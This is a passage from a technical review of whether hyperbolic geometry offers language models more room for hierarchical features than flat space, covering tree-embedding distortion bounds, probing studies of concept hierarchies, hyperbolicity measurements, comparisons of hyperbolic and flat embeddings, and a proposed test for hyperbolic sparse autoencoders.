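Much of the remaining distortion comes from measuring distance in a straight line. With city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate, flat space represents every finite tree exactly. If each edge has its own axis, the distance between two vertices is the total length of the edges on the path between them. *Dimension reduction for finite trees in L_1* (2011) proves that, for any fixed small error, a tree with n points needs at most a number of dimensions proportional to log n. Tree-like distances therefore don't require curved space, although linear probes and cosines don't use city-block distance.

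Hyperbolic geometry retains a theoretical advantage over straight-line distance. Lee, Naor and Peres report that Bourgain's theorem also settled a question of Mikhail Gromov's by showing that no flat space, even one with infinitely many dimensions, can hold the entire hyperbolic plane with finite distortion. They proved that an infinite tree fits into flat space with finite distortion unless it contains arbitrarily large binary trees, so a very deep tree still fits if it doesn't branch repeatedly.

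Kaushik and colleagues give a larger lower bound for complete binary trees, $\sqrt{\log n}$. This contradicts Matoušek's upper bound if n is the number of points. Linial and Saks (2002), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, state Bourgain's bound in the same form, but their n is the depth of the tree. Confusing the two meanings of n may have produced the larger bound, which would exaggerate the case for hyperbolic space.

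### The advantage depends on dimension

When the number of dimensions is small, flat space is much worse at trees. The simplest case is a star, in which n leaves are all joined to one central vertex. Any two leaves are 2 apart in the tree, so an embedding that doesn't shrink any distance leaves room for a ball of radius 1 around each. With a distortion of D, all these balls lie within D + 1 of the centre. Comparing volumes gives

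$$D \ge n^{1/d} - 1$$

Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, use this argument to show that some trees need a distortion of order $n^{1/d}$. They also report Gupta's upper bound of order $L^{1/(d-1)}$ for a tree with L leaves, from *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (2000), and prove that no bound based only on the number of leaves can do better. In the plane, they embed trees whose edges all have length 1 with a distortion of order √n, which is the best possible in the worst case.

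The table compares flat space with the hyperbolic plane for two large trees. The figures for two, three and ten flat dimensions come from comparing volumes, and the true distortions may be higher. The other figures are approximate results for specific constructions, so better constructions may exist.

| Space | Star with a million leaves | Binary tree with 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 2 dimensions | At least 999 | At least 51 |
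| Flat, 3 dimensions | At least 99 | At least 5 |
| Flat, 10 dimensions | At least 3 | No useful limit from volume |
| Flat, 4,096 dimensions | 1.5 or less | 3 or less |
| Hyperbolic plane, radius up to 38 | 1.5 or less | 1.2 or less |

For the star, 4,096 flat dimensions do about as well as the hyperbolic plane with 64-bit numbers. The leaves can point in a million nearly perpendicular directions, which puts them about 1.4 apart instead of the correct 2. Hyperbolic space with 4,096 dimensions would bring the distortion close to 1, only a factor of 1.5 better than flat space.

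The advantage of hyperbolic space is therefore large when d is well below ln n, which is about 14 for a million points. At that dimension $n^{1/d}$ has fallen to 2.7, and it approaches 1 as d grows further. Kaushik and colleagues argue that flat space fails when embeddings are compressed into very few dimensions, because a binary tree of depth ℓ needs at least on the order of ℓ/log ℓ dimensions for bounded distortion. That supports using hyperbolic space for embeddings with two or three dimensions, but a language model easily meets the requirement in flat space. For a tree with 20 levels and a distortion of 3, comparing volumes rules out only flat spaces with three or fewer dimensions.

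Even a wide layer could benefit from hyperbolic geometry if it stored many separate hierarchies in only two or three dimensions each. The bounds for small d would then apply to each hierarchy. The network would still need to combine points from different hierarchies, which it could do by giving each hierarchy its own perpendicular subspace. Hyperbolic geometry would save dimensions within each hierarchy, but the layer's total number of dimensions would still limit how many perpendicular subspaces it could hold.

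## How do language models store hierarchies?

The main argument for hyperbolic space is that it can represent trees, and therefore hierarchies, in few dimensions. Language models represent hierarchies such as "dog", "mammal" and "animal" in flat space, and linear tools can recover much of that structure. Studies so far give little reason to think that describing it requires curved space.

### A parent plus a perpendicular offset

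*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a geometry for hierarchies from how adding a concept's vector to a language model's final activation should change the probabilities of words. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without making "dog" more likely relative to "eagle".

This requirement determines the angles. Adding a vector v raises the score of token y by $v \cdot g_y$, where $g_y$ is the token's vector in the output layer. The odds between "dog" and "eagle" stay the same only if v has the same inner product with both. The "animal" vector must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for a parent and its child:

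$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Here $\ell$ is a concept's vector. The child's vector is the parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset. If the parent's vector and the offset are equally long, parent and child have a cosine of 0.71, like "starts with E" and the "elephant" latent. A set of alternatives forms a polytope with one corner for each. Four alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron.

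Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the held-out 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. They found similar results with Llama 3 8B. All these tests concern the output layer.

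### Angles depend on the inner product

The perpendicular offsets appear in a particular set of coordinates. To get these coordinates, Park and colleagues shift the origin of the token vectors and multiply them by an invertible matrix A, then multiply the activations by the inverse of A's transpose. The two changes cancel when the model compares an activation with the tokens, so its predictions stay the same, but the angles between token vectors change. Park and colleagues call the inner product in the new coordinates the causal inner product, because it should make concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and a person's sex, perpendicular. They estimate A by whitening, which rescales the token vectors until they vary equally in every direction.

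The same freedom exists wherever the next step of a network is linear. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, replaces a hidden activation h with Dh and the next weights W with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix D. The output doesn't change, but the inner product of two activations u and v becomes

$$u^T G\, v, \qquad G = D^T D$$

Cain made such changes in two small image classifiers. Their predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, each activation kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

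The causal inner product uses the same G at every point, so its geometry is flat. Distances under any constant G are ordinary distances after a fixed stretch. The shortest paths are still straight lines, the angles of a triangle still add up to 180 degrees, and the volume of a ball still grows as $r^d$. In a curved space, G has to vary from point to point in a way that no change of coordinates can remove. In the Poincaré ball, for example, G grows without limit towards the edge.

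### The same pattern in random vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the perpendicular offsets and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They replaced the trained token vectors with random ones and found the same patterns.

Suppose 100 animal words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and 40 of them are mammals. Let each category's vector be the average of its words' vectors. The "animal" vector then has a squared length of 1/100, and its inner product with the "mammal" vector is 40/(100 × 40), which is also 1/100. The offset from "animal" to "mammal" is therefore perpendicular to "animal", whatever the words mean, because the mammals are a subset of the animals.

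Random vectors in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions are close enough to perpendicular for this to hold approximately. Whitening also brings trained vectors closer to perpendicular, because it lowers their average squared overlap, relative to their lengths, to the Welch minimum. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but random vectors also pass the test with that estimate. The polytopes are even less surprising, since almost any four vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron.

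The objection doesn't explain the result of the test on the remaining words. If the vectors were random, 70% of the mammal words would not help identify the other 30%, and the shuffled vectors failed this test. Gemma's token vectors therefore encode membership of many WordNet categories. The perpendicular offsets add little evidence about how the model relates those categories to one another.

### Hierarchy from word counts

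Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a more specific pattern from how often words appear near each other. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, relative to their individual frequencies. The strength of this association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words:

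$$f(s) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta s}$$

In word2vec, an early word-embedding method, the inner products of the vectors approximate these associations. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted β is 1.235. Words one step apart in the tree should have a cosine of about 0.29, words two steps apart 0.08 and words four steps apart 0.007.

Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions of variation in such a set divide the tree from coarse to fine. The first direction depends only on depth, and the second separates plants from animals. Two further directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The broad division comes before the finer ones because it involves more words, so more of the associations contribute to it.

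Researchers sampled many 15-word binary trees from WordNet and compared the predicted directions with the real ones. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B's token vectors matched the prediction much better than a version with shuffled words, and the match in Gemma did not depend on whitening. Random vectors would not be expected to divide a tree in this order, so they are less likely to pass this test by accident than the one for perpendicular offsets.

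The word-count model also reproduces the nearly perpendicular offsets. Nava and Wyart compare these with offsets from mismatched parents, which are far from perpendicular. That comparison doesn't answer the objection from Golechha and colleagues, because random vectors would show the same difference. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a and b − a is −0.71.

The theory covers word2vec and words with a single meaning, and it doesn't describe how a transformer learns. It shows that a hierarchical arrangement can appear without a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy, though a model could still use the arrangement.

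### Reading hierarchies inside the model

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines the layers before the output. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), uses a linear map to approximate what the model does between reading "Osaka is part of" and producing "Japan", with a separate map for each subject area and each level of the hierarchy. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that places in Japan should share.

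Sakata and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained and tested on different branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They also edited activations by subtracting the direction for the true parent and adding the direction for another. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more likely than the old one. The table compares LHE with directions from an ordinary linear classifier in Llama 3.1 8B.

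| Subject area | Correct parent, LHE | Correct parent, classifier | Successful edits, LHE | Successful edits, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so these scores are for relations it already knew. The edits changed every layer and worked less well in some models. On examples that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B changed its answer for only 12% of organisms. Using separate maps also meant that the researchers supplied each concept's level in advance, so the method doesn't show that the model represents depth in one consistent way.

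LHE worked best with subspaces of about 150 to 250 dimensions, in layers with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Different subject areas used different subspaces, although the hierarchies inside them had similar shapes. These subspaces are much larger than the two or three dimensions per hierarchy that the previous section left open as a possibility, where curvature would save the most room. The location hierarchy has about 28,000 entries, so hyperbolic space would have a large advantage only well below ten dimensions.

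Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, found much smaller subspaces, but for much smaller trees. Their models received a binary tree of three or seven randomly numbered nodes and had to write out the shortest path between nodes. Dawes and colleagues recorded the activations at the node numbers in the answer and reduced them to their ten main directions of variation. They then trained a linear projection B into two to five dimensions, so that

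$$\lVert B x_i - B x_j \rVert \approx \text{number of steps between nodes } i \text{ and } j$$

A separate probe tested for a direction that tracks a node's depth. Both probes worked well on new examples, especially in the later layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and on problems the model solved. The distance probe also worked on trees two levels deeper, but the depth probe did much worse, with a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3.

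To test whether the model uses these directions, Dawes and colleagues removed a six-dimensional subspace containing both probes while the model wrote its answer. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation in the model's reasoning text, and less than when they removed the six main directions at the node numbers. Because the probes lie within the ten main directions at the node numbers, removing the subspace probably also erases much of the information that distinguishes the nodes. The test therefore shows that accuracy depends on the subspace, but not that it depends specifically on information about the tree's shape.

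The structure was weaker in less artificial tasks. On GSM8K word problems, where another language model had labelled the hierarchy of reasoning steps, the reasoning model's distance probe had a correlation of 0.29 and its depth probe 0.49. Removing the distance probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same size. The drops in a chat model were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Results on HiBench, a collection of hierarchical tasks, were mixed because the removal also corrected some wrong answers.

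### Flat and hyperbolic probes compared

None of these studies tested whether a hyperbolic probe would do better than a flat one. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, made that comparison on 1,000 logic problems. It used a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have the same architecture. Each probe mapped activations into a five-dimensional space, either flat or hyperbolic, and predicted the number of reasoning steps between two points in a problem. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, a post by the paper's author, gives the rank correlations between the predictions and the true number of steps.

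| Model and layer | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, last layer | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| Reasoning model, layers 8 to 21 | About 0.97 | Above 0.90 |
| Reasoning model, last layer | 0.488 | 0.967 |

The flat probe failed only in the late layers of the reasoning model. The post attributes this to a curved structure in the activations. But the problems are chains of one to five steps, without branches. A chain fits exactly on a straight line in either geometry, so these problems don't test the advantage that hyperbolic space has for trees.

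Because both geometries can represent a chain, the paper concludes that the difference must come from the model's representation. It could also come from how the probes handle unusual activations. The variance of the reasoning model's activation lengths more than tripled between layers 25 and 27. Mapping points into the Poincaré ball compresses large lengths, which could make the hyperbolic probe less sensitive to outliers. Testing a flat probe with the same compression, or one trained on activations of equal length, would separate this effect from curvature.

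The choice of tokens mattered as much as the choice between the hyperbolic and flat probes. In another test at the last layer, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as "therefore" and "wait", but 0.390 on an average over all tokens. The experiments also used compressed 4-bit versions of the models, which may have changed the activations. The collapse of the flat probe is worth explaining, but it is weak evidence for curvature.

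### Measuring how tree-like distances are

Gromov hyperbolicity is a way to test for tree-like distances without training a probe. Four points can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, add the distances within the two pairs, and call the sums $s_1 \le s_2 \le s_3$. The hyperbolicity of the four points is

$$\delta = \frac{s_3 - s_2}{2}$$

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is zero. Dividing δ by the largest distance in the whole set removes the effect of scale.

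Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this measure to ten open models and four sets of prompts covering mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness. Each of their 818,904 measurements covered the token activations of one prompt at one layer, using 2,000 sets of four tokens. The middle layers appeared least tree-like, and the last layers more tree-like. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median for each set of prompts was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.549 and 0.676 in the last layer. Model size mattered less than layer, model family and specialised training.

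The medians that Yang and colleagues report are impossible under the formula they print. They used ordinary flat distances, for which the formula can't give a value above 0.293, but their lowest median is 0.310. A square reaches the limit. If its sides have length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41, and dividing by the diagonal, 1.41, gives 0.293. No other arrangement gives a higher value, by Ptolemy's inequality, which limits the diagonals of any four points in flat space in terms of their sides.

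Doubling δ before dividing, as some researchers do, raises the limit only to 0.586, still far below 0.995. The printed formula can't give more than 0.5, even for distances that don't come from flat space.

The comparisons between layers and models could still hold if the actual calculation ranks activations in the same order as the printed formula. Scores fell from the middle layers to the last for every combination of model and prompts. On code prompts, a version of Qwen2.5 trained for coding scored 0.438 in the last layer, compared with 0.676 for the base model. In a follow-up test on generated code, the gap remained under three other ways of measuring distance. But with activations rescaled to equal length, the gap was 0.308, which is more than the formula's entire range. These layers and models differ in some measurable way, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether they differ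 in how tree-like they are.

### Do tree-like distances need curved space?

Squared straight-line distance, like city-block distance, represents trees exactly in flat space. In the same arrangement, with one axis per edge and edges of length 1, it equals the number of edges between two nodes. In Nava and Wyart's idealised model, inner products also represent the tree exactly, because the cosine between two words determines the number of steps between them.

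Vectors can have a low hyperbolicity, δ, without being arranged in a hierarchy. Perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, like the leaves of a star (a tree with one level), so δ is zero for any four of them. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions come close to this, with a typical δ below 1% of the largest distance. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) takes hyperbolic characteristics of token embeddings as a sign of a latent tree. Supporting that inference requires comparing the embeddings with random vectors of the same dimension, and preferably showing that the tree has more than one level.

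Superposition tends to produce distances that are not tree-like. If two perpendicular features of equal strength can each be present or absent, the four combinations form a square, the least tree-like arrangement that flat space allows. In hyperbolic space with a curvature of −1, δ, which measures how far distances depart from those of a tree, can't exceed 0.69, however far apart the points are. A figure with four equal sides and diagonals of length 20 would therefore need sides of at least 19.3, compared with 14.1 in a flat square. The point with both features would be almost as close to the point with neither as the points with only one feature are. Hyperbolic distances can describe a single hierarchy compactly, but they fit independent features poorly when many of them combine in one activation.

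## Do models built in hyperbolic space do better at equal size?

Hyperbolic embeddings often outperform flat ones of the same dimension when the data form a tree and the space has only a few dimensions. Researchers have also reported gains in wider spaces and on less clearly hierarchical data, but many of these gains shrink when the flat model is trained well, or seem to come from the training loss rather than the extra room in hyperbolic space. None of these experiments tests whether hyperbolic space can hold more features in superposition.

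### Embedding WordNet

Much of the interest in hyperbolic embeddings goes back to *Poincaré embeddings for learning hierarchical representations* (2017) by Maximillian Nickel and Douwe Kiela. They gave each WordNet noun a point in the Poincaré ball and trained the points so that nouns with an "is a" relation, such as "dog" and "mammal", lay close together. These embeddings represented the hierarchy better than flat ones and generalised better.

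Flat space is more competitive when it has many dimensions. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and Benton in which high-dimensional flat embeddings represented WordNet-like trees competitively. This fits the distortion bounds, which put flat space at a large disadvantage only in low dimensions.

*Hyperbolic Residual Quantization* (Piękos, Kayal and Karatzoglou, 2025) compares flat and hyperbolic codes on the WordNet nouns. Residual quantization turns a vector into a short list of codebook entries. It picks the entry closest to the vector, subtracts it, picks the entry in a second codebook closest to the remainder, and so on. The sum of the chosen entries approximates the vector. The hyperbolic version measures distances in the Poincaré ball and uses Möbius addition and subtraction.

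Piękos and colleagues trained both kinds of code on 82,115 nouns, then trained the same type of transformer to predict a noun's more general terms from its code. The table shows how often the right term was among the top ten guesses when the codes used four codebooks of 256 entries.

| Dimensions | Flat codes | Hyperbolic codes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 70.9% | 80.0% |
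| 32 | 67.3% | 79.2% |

The hyperbolic codes also did better with every other codebook size and code length. The gap doubles between 4 and 32 dimensions, but a lack of room can't explain this, because a flat space with 32 dimensions contains every four-dimensional arrangement, with the other 28 coordinates set to zero. The flat codes must have got worse because of how they were trained or quantized.

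In a second experiment, a recommender system used codes made from product and film descriptions to predict a customer's next choice. The hyperbolic codes improved 14 of 16 scores, but the gains were small. For beauty products, the system's top ten recommendations included the customer's next choice 5.01% of the time with hyperbolic codes, compared with 4.83% with flat codes.

This quantizer is quite close to a hyperbolic version of an SAE's dictionary. Four codebooks of 256 entries each make a dictionary of 1,024, with four entries active on each input. Unlike SAE latents, the entries have no adjustable strength, and each codebook must supply exactly one entry per input. The fixed sequence of codebooks determines the order of the Möbius additions.

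The formulas printed by Piękos and colleagues don't recover the original vector, even when the second codebook contains the remainder exactly. They subtract a codebook entry e from a vector r as r ⊕ (−e) and later add this remainder to e. If r is (0, 0.5) and e is (0.5, 0), the result is (0.38, 0.58). Computing the remainder as (−e) ⊕ r would give back r. The WordNet scores don't depend directly on the reconstruction, because the transformer receives only the list of chosen entries.

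### A 32-dimensional text embedding

Kaushik and colleagues start their argument directly from a fixed number of dimensions. Their method, HERL, compresses the output of an existing encoder without retraining the encoder. For text, they use NV-Embed-V2, which produces 4,096-dimensional embeddings. A small network shortens each embedding, and an exponential map places the result in hyperbolic space. The training loss pulls each text towards texts that were close to it in the original embedding and pushes it away from others. After training, they drop the exponential map and use the short vector as an ordinary flat embedding.

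The table compares HERL, trained without labels, with the original embeddings and with Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), a flat sparse-coding method. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Original, 4,096 dimensions | HERL, 32 dimensions | CSR, 32 active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying requests by intent | 93.58 | 94.39 | 89.86 |
| Classifying banking queries | 92.20 | 92.88 | 91.02 |
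| Classifying tweets by sentiment | 79.73 | 79.51 | 78.55 |
| Clustering biology papers by title | 49.60 | 48.47 | 49.13 |
| Clustering biology papers by title and abstract | 53.61 | 48.18 | 53.49 |
| Clustering newsgroup posts | 64.82 | 62.85 | 63.05 |
| Retrieving financial answers | 62.65 | 50.70 | 57.54 |
| Retrieving medical documents | 43.97 | 45.67 | 38.06 |
| Retrieving evidence for scientific claims (SciFact) | 77.93 | 55.70 | 71.17 |

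HERL preserves classification accuracy with 1/128 of the dimensions, but performs much worse on two of the three retrieval tests. Most of the paper's other text baselines use different encoders, so geometry may explain little of their lower scores.

CSR is a more informative comparison, and it beats HERL on five of the nine tests. Kaushik and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison because it selects its active entries from a vector four times as long as the encoder's. CSR does use more storage, since recording which 32 of its 16,384 entries are active takes about 330 bits, as much as ten extra 32-bit numbers. But HERL needed far more than ten extra dimensions to match CSR on SciFact, where HERL scored 71.62 with 8,192 dimensions.

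Kaushik and colleagues also trained the same network with a flat loss, which they tuned separately. At 32 dimensions, the network scored 79.5 on tweet sentiment with the hyperbolic loss and 68.1 with the flat loss. On clustering biology papers by title, it scored 48.5 with the hyperbolic loss and 40.7 with the flat loss. The flat loss was slightly better for retrieving medical documents.

The result on tweets is poor evidence that flat space lacks room, though. The tweets have only three sentiment labels, so a linear classifier computes only three scores from an embedding, and three well-chosen flat dimensions could preserve the original accuracy of 79.7. Training with the flat loss did not produce such dimensions even with 32 available. The hyperbolic loss also did better on classification and clustering at 8,192 dimensions, twice the width of the original embedding, where a shortage of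 room is even less plausible.

One possible explanation is that the two losses weight pairs of texts differently. If the angle between two vectors of length 5 grows from 10 to 90 degrees, their flat distance rises from 0.87 to 7.1, a factor of eight. Their hyperbolic distance, with a curvature of −1, rises only from 5.1 to 9.3. Hyperbolic distance grows mostly at small angles, so the hyperbolic loss gives relatively more weight to separating close neighbours. A flat loss that uses the logarithm of the distance would have a similar effect, so it would be a useful control.

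An experiment on images fits the argument that hyperbolic space offers more room better. Increasing the curvature up to a point clearly improved 8-dimensional embeddings but had little effect on 3,072-dimensional ones. Even so, with CSR at eight active entries, an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class 67.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for HERL without labels and 64.6% for HERL with labels.

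Kaushik and colleagues attribute HERL's weak retrieval to cosine similarity, which ignores vector length and so discards the distance from the centre. Ranking documents by hyperbolic distance improved scores on all three retrieval tests without retraining. They also built a fully hyperbolic version of the network, which took 4.3 times as long to train and improved results only marginally, if at all. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the training objective.

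### Fine-tuning and "cognitive crowding"

Yang et al. use hyperbolic space to fine-tune language models. Their method, HypLoRA, is a version of LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They report substantial improvements on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning across several base models.

Part of their motivation is that common tokens lie near the origin of the embedding space and rare ones lie further out, much as general terms lie near the centre of a hyperbolic tree. But frequency is a poor measure of generality, since "mammal" is more general than "dog" but less common. The reasoning scores also don't measure how many features a model can store, so the gains could come from other effects of the new update rule.

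*Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the room argument to language models more directly. Experts labeled 6,514 social-media posts for emotion, thinking style, stance and intent, and GPT-4o got all four labels right on only 5.7% of the posts. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to "cognitive crowding", meaning that the labels form a hierarchy that needs exponentially growing room, while the room in a language model's flat space grows too slowly.

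GPT-4o's accuracy on the individual labels already explains the low score. It was right about emotion on 51.6% of posts, thinking style on 32.6%, stance on 66.0% and intent on 48.3%. If its errors on the four labels were independent, it would get all of them right on

$$0.516 \times 0.326 \times 0.660 \times 0.483 \approx 5.4\%$$

of posts, close to the actual figure. The same calculation gives 27% for the human experts, who scored 31%. There is no extra failure on the combined task for crowding to explain.

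A layer with 4,096 dimensions also has enough room to give each of the 9 × 8 × 3 × 7 = 1,512 possible label combinations its own perpendicular direction. Zhong and colleagues cite a Gromov hyperbolicity of about 1% as evidence of the hierarchy, but random high-dimensional vectors can score that low too.

The HyCoLLM system first trains a hyperbolic network to separate the labels, then trains a language model to align its activations with that network. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the share of posts with four correct labels rose from 10.9% after ordinary fine-tuning to 15.5%. Replacing the hyperbolic geometry with flat geometry lowered the share to 12.2%. Removing any one of the other five components tested lowered it to between 11.7% and 12.5%, so the geometry mattered about as much as each of the other five.

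The hyperbolic network may be a good teacher, but the finished language model doesn't need it and achieves its 15.5% improvement with ordinary flat activations.

### Better flat baselines

A flat baseline can also do badly because of a programming error. In *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, Katsman and Gilbert (2024) found one in the code for an influential 2019 paper by Chami and colleagues. Several later papers reused this code. Two lines forced the flat baseline's vectors into a ball of radius 1. Katsman and Gilbert removed the two lines and made a small change for numerical stability.

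The table shows the effect on two graphs. Disease is a perfect tree, and Airport is close to one. Link prediction tests how well a model predicts which nodes are connected, and node classification tests how well it assigns nodes to the right class.

| Test | Flat baseline, original | Flat baseline, corrected | Best hyperbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, link prediction | 72.6 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
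| Disease, node classification | 28.8 | 80.3 | 96.0 |
| Airport, link prediction | 89.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Airport, node classification | 68.6 | 95.9 | 97.4 |

The corrected baseline, which used only the nodes' features and not the graph, came close to the best hyperbolic model on every test except node classification on Disease. A model can therefore solve link prediction on Disease without using the tree, so that task is a poor test of how well a space represents trees.

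Better tuning also helped flat models on WN18RR, a set of word relations from WordNet. At 32 dimensions, it raised the best flat model's score from 0.463 to 0.466 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The best hyperbolic model scored 0.472. Its remaining advantage was small, although it was larger for placing the right answer in the top ten (55.3% compared with 53.4%).

Katsman and Gilbert then built a test that requires models to use a tree's structure. Their Tree1111 dataset is a tree of 1,111 nodes, with ten branches at each split and random node features that carry no information about the tree. In link prediction, where guessing scores 50, the hyperbolic model HyboNet scored 68.4, a standard flat graph network scored 55.5, and a baseline that ignores the graph scored 54.4. This is one of the clearer results in favour of hyperbolic models, but HyboNet and the flat network differ in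 more than their geometry, so a version of HyboNet without curvature would be a better control.

The advantage also depended on the features being uninformative. Katsman and Gilbert made each node's features partly copy its parent's. Once the parent's features had a weight of 0.4, the baseline without the graph could solve the task almost perfectly.

### Hyperbolic models that stay nearly flat

A model built in hyperbolic space gains little from curvature if its points stay near the centre. Kim and colleagues checked this in three families of vision-language models, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, which place images and text in a shared hyperbolic space. The models' designers intended general concepts such as "animal" to lie near the centre and specific ones such as "golden retriever" further out.

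If the curvature is −c and ρ is the length of a point's Lorentz coordinates after the first, the effect of curvature depends on

$$u = \sqrt{c}\,\rho$$

At u = 0.84, curvature stretches short distances around the centre by 10%. In the seven published models that Kim and colleagues audited, the largest u for images was 0.37, where the stretch is 2.2%. In two of these models, the median ratio of hyperbolic to flat distance was between 0.998 and 0.999. Retraining with looser limits on the curvature left the models in this nearly flat range.

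These models also use entailment cones to represent hierarchy. The cone for "dog" should contain the points for images of dogs. Its half-angle is arcsin(2K/u), where K is a constant, so the cone widens as u shrinks and reaches 90 degrees at u = 2K. A cone that wide covers half the space, so containing the right images is weak evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy. Training can widen the cones by reducing the curvature, which lowers the penalty for misplaced images. In the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, this penalty contributed most to the fall in curvature, though the curvature also fell when they removed the penalty.

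Kim and colleagues then tested whether specific concepts lie further from the centre than their own parents. A simple count could be misleading, because specific concepts may lie further out as a group regardless of their parents, so the team compared real parent–child pairs with shuffled ones. In the published models, the two differed by at most about 5 percentage points, and the team detected no order specific to the real pairs. The test had only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.5 points, so a weaker order could still exist.

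Good benchmark results are consistent with this audit. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ibrahimi and colleagues in which hyperbolic models beat CLIP, a standard flat model, at tasks such as resolving ambiguity. Since the distances are almost flat, this advantage is more likely due to differences in training than to curvature. Kim and colleagues also cite Chou and Alam, who found that flat variants of CLIP can match or outperform hyperbolic models.

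Grossmann and Flo found a clearer difference under matched conditions in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*. They started from CLIP features of 81,446 paintings in 27 styles and learned one representative point, or prototype, for each style, either in flat space or in the Poincaré ball. A training term encouraged the prototypes to follow a tree of styles.

Across 150 training runs, hyperbolic prototypes were better than flat ones at keeping related styles close together. Recall of sibling styles among the five nearest neighbours was 8.7 percentage points higher, and recall of cousins was 15.2 points higher. The advantage held with three different reference trees. But the results of comparing the whole tree depended on which reference tree was used, and Grossmann and Flo don't claim a winner there. Each prototype is a separate point representing a single style,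 so these results don't show whether hyperbolic space is better for storing many features in one vector.

### A fair test for sparse autoencoders

None of these experiments trained an SAE with a hyperbolic decoder on a language model's activations. A fair test would use the same m, k and number of parameters for the flat and hyperbolic versions. The simplest way to set this up is to make the curvature, −c, adjustable. At c = 0 Möbius addition becomes ordinary addition, so the same program can train both versions. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, each version would have about 6.3 million parameters.

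The test should also separate the effect of the decoder from that of the loss, since HERL shows that a hyperbolic loss can help even when the final vectors are flat. Researchers could train four kinds of SAE, pairing either flat or Möbius addition in the decoder with either flat or hyperbolic distance in the loss. They should score all four by the squared error in the original activations, because the language model's next layer receives those activations. Scoring by hyperbolic distance would favour the SAEs trained to reduce it.

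The result of Möbius addition also depends on the order in which features are added. Within one hierarchy, the decoder could add "animal" before "dog", but "dog" and "French" have no natural order. The decoder could use one fixed order for the whole dictionary, and repeating the experiment with a different order would show how much the choice affects the results.

The first tests should use artificial activations with known features. SynthSAEBench is a good starting point because two-thirds of its 16,384 features belong to trees. But it adds features in flat space, which favours a flat decoder. A second dataset could combine the features in each tree by Möbius addition, and a third could have no hierarchy. If the hyperbolic SAE did better only on the second dataset, that would show it suits hyperbolic data, but not that language models produce such data.

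Testing models with different numbers of dimensions would help show whether a hyperbolic model's advantage comes from extra room or better training. For 16,384 features, ln N is about 10, so any benefit from extra room should be greatest below ten dimensions and nearly disappear by 768. It should also shrink as k grows, because hyperbolic boundaries that detect many features at once have to lie near the centre. If the advantage stays the same or grows with dimension, as in the WordNet codes, that would suggest a difference in training.

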